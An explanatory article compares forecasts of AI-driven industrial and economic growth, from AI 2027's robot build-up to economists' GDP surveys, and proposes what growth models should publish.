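*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario about AI companies and governments, has the fastest timeline. In the version where the race between the United States and China continues, AI systems far surpass human ability by the end of 2027. During 2028 they direct human workers, through phones and augmented-reality glasses, to build factories in special economic zones. By the end of that year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

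*AI 2027* estimates that the zones' economy would double in about a year if it were fully autonomous. Because it can trade with everyone else, it would grow faster than that. One reason given for the estimate is that a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. In the scenario, economic growth speeds up roughly thirtyfold (about 1.5 orders of magnitude) within a few years. Starting from 3% a year, growth would reach about 95%, and output would double about once a year.

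In the scenario, robots and factories fill the zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030. But if production doubled once a year from a million robots a month, the zones would make only about 22 million more robots by then, a quarter of the world's annual car production. Robots and factories could fill that much of the ocean so soon only if doubling times fell far below a year during 2029. Kokotajlo and Alexander's team mention that doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or even hours, but don't say when.

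The robot numbers for 2028 would also be hard to reach. In the third quarter of 2026, humanoid makers shipped robots at a rate of about 64,000 a year. To reach a million a month by the end of 2028, they would have to double output about every four months, and it has recently doubled every seven months. The comparison is imperfect because the scenario's million could include other kinds of robot.

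### What forecasts of GDP add

Economists expect much slower growth, even when asked to assume very capable AI. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, highly accurate forecasters and the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper. The median economist expected American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year in 2045–2049, which would double it every 28 years.

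The survey also described a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and robots can help in any home or factory. These abilities count only if they are as cheap and reliable as human work. Economists gave the scenario a 14% chance. Their median forecast for annual GDP growth in 2045–2049, if the scenario happened, was 3.5%, which would double GDP in about 20 years. The median AI expert expected 5.3%, which would double it in about 13 years.

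Binder reads low growth forecasts as an unstated prediction that full automation won't happen. The survey is only a partial test of that reading, because its scenario covers most tasks rather than all of them. Someone could accept the scenario and still expect the remaining tasks to limit growth. Economists also gave reasons for low growth that apply to any technology. They pointed out that electricity, cars and computers took decades to raise productivity, and cited ageing populations and shortages of energy and chips.

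Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. More evidence on AI progress alone therefore wouldn't settle the disagreement among these experts.

The survey is less informative about the fastest possibilities. To stop a few extreme answers from dominating, the researchers capped growth at 10% a year when they pooled the forecasts, though some AI experts had forecast much faster growth. A forecast of 12% growth therefore counts the same in the pooled figures as a forecast that output will double every year.

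*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Claude developer Anthropic, includes an extreme case in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030. That is far above mainstream estimates but only two-fifths of a doubling.

The AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, offers *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and limit robot production. World GDP still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a footnote that one reader quoted. That is 7.6 doublings in ten years, or one about every 16 months.

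The table puts these forecasts side by side.

| Forecast | When the clock starts | Growth afterwards | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence, end of 2027 | A million robots a month by the end of 2028 | About a year or less for the robot economy |
| Binder | Full automation, no date | 20 million robots by year 4, hundreds of millions by year 8 | About a year between those points |
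| Lee | Working prototype, no date | 100 million to a billion robots in 10–20 years | 7–18 months from 10,000 robots |
| Epoch AI | All cognitive work automated, about 2035 | Hundreds of millions of robots or more by 2038 | 2–6 months, depending on how many exist in 2035 |
| AI Futures Project (recommended path) | Start of the 2030s | World GDP up 200-fold in ten years | 16 months |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | American GDP grows 3.5% a year in 2045–2049 | 20 years |
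| Karger and colleagues, AI experts | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | American GDP grows 5.3% a year in 2045–2049 | 13 years |

Forecasts that count robots give fairly similar doubling times and differ mostly in when the growth starts. The survey forecasts slower growth, partly because it measures GDP, which includes services that could stay slow while factories multiplied. But at 3.5% growth, an industrial explosion could be happening only in a very small part of the economy.

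### When the clock might start

The most recent starting dates come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

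Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR attributed most of the increase to AI itself, and Lifland's group converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

The group's earlier forecasts show how unstable such dates are. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) then reported almost no change in August, three months before the big revision. Shifting the starting date by more than a year matters as much as changing d from 3 to 5.

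The Epoch AI researchers were also unsure. One gave a 90% range for full cognitive automation from 2027 to somewhere between 2045 and 2050. One also said that their shared story was only the single most likely path, and that a median forecast might be a decade later.

Some of the cognitive progress they discussed has already happened. They expected AI to solve a famous problem in mathematics or physics by the end of the decade, and Binder noted that by August 2026 AI systems had begun producing original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics. This is good reason to take early dates for cognitive work seriously, but it helps little in predicting when robots will be able to do physical work such as repairing a furnace.

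AI-directed human labour can begin once AI automates white-collar work. Full automation comes later, and estimates of the gap differ widely. Sevilla and Edelman allowed about three years between the two. Lee thinks an AI system could run a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything those people do at a reasonable cost.

Suppose AI can do all white-collar work by the start of 2028. Lifland and colleagues give this early date a 35–65% chance. The table adds each gap to that date and then applies the two curves from earlier in this section.

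| Gap before full automation | Year 0 | Thousandfold growth, middle case | Thousandfold growth, cautious curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 2031 | 2035 | 2041 |
| Ten years | 2038 | 2042 | 2048 |

Changing the gap moves the date by seven years and switching growth curves moves it by about six, so better growth models would remove only part of the uncertainty, even if everyone agreed on 2028.

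The cautious dates may also count some of the delay twice. If companies spend the gap before year 0 building machine shops and power stations with AI-directed workers, they will already have finished much of the rebuilding that makes the first doubling slow. In *AI 2027*, most of the new factories are used to build more factories while people are doing the physical work.

### What a model should publish

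Five pieces of information would let readers compare and test industrial-explosion models.

- **Units.** A modeller should say whether robots, capital, energy or GDP is doubling. Careful units also expose mistakes. The footnote in *AI 2040* gave growth of "200x orders of magnitude", and a reader pointed out that this couldn't be right.
- **Start condition.** "After AGI" could mean that AI can do office work, that a capable robot exists, or that machines can do every job. On the estimates above, these events could be ten years apart.
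- **A dated axis.** Years since the start condition are enough. Readers can then add whichever starting date they find most plausible, and update it without redoing the growth model.
- **A range for each input.** The modeller should show how far the result moves when each input changes. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* is a useful example. It ran many simulations to compare a world of AI agents with a world of AI tools, and found that agents raised annual GDP growth by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The median was only 2.6, because a few simulations produced enormous growth. RAND also identified which inputs mattered most, including how much computing power it takes to run an agent.
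- **An early milestone that could prove the model wrong.** It should fall within the first year or two, while the answer can still affect decisions.

Dated milestones have already made it possible to check forecasts of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first-year predictions with what happened and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% after more data arrived. At 65%, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would end in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027. If the robot build-up were delayed by the same amount, the zones would reach a million robots a month in mid-2030.

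In Binder's model, machinery output should double within months of full automation, long before energy output does, which makes that doubling a good early milestone. Construction delays would push it back somewhat. If machines could do every job and machinery output had still not doubled after two years, either investors weren't responding as Binder assumes or something the model leaves out was holding them back.

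Other signs should appear before full automation. Cotra would track how quickly robot hands improve and how many humanoids companies make. She also wants someone to map every job in the AI supply chain and record each year how many people each job still needs. Lee would watch what robots cost and how easily owners can repair them. He said rapid growth in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong.
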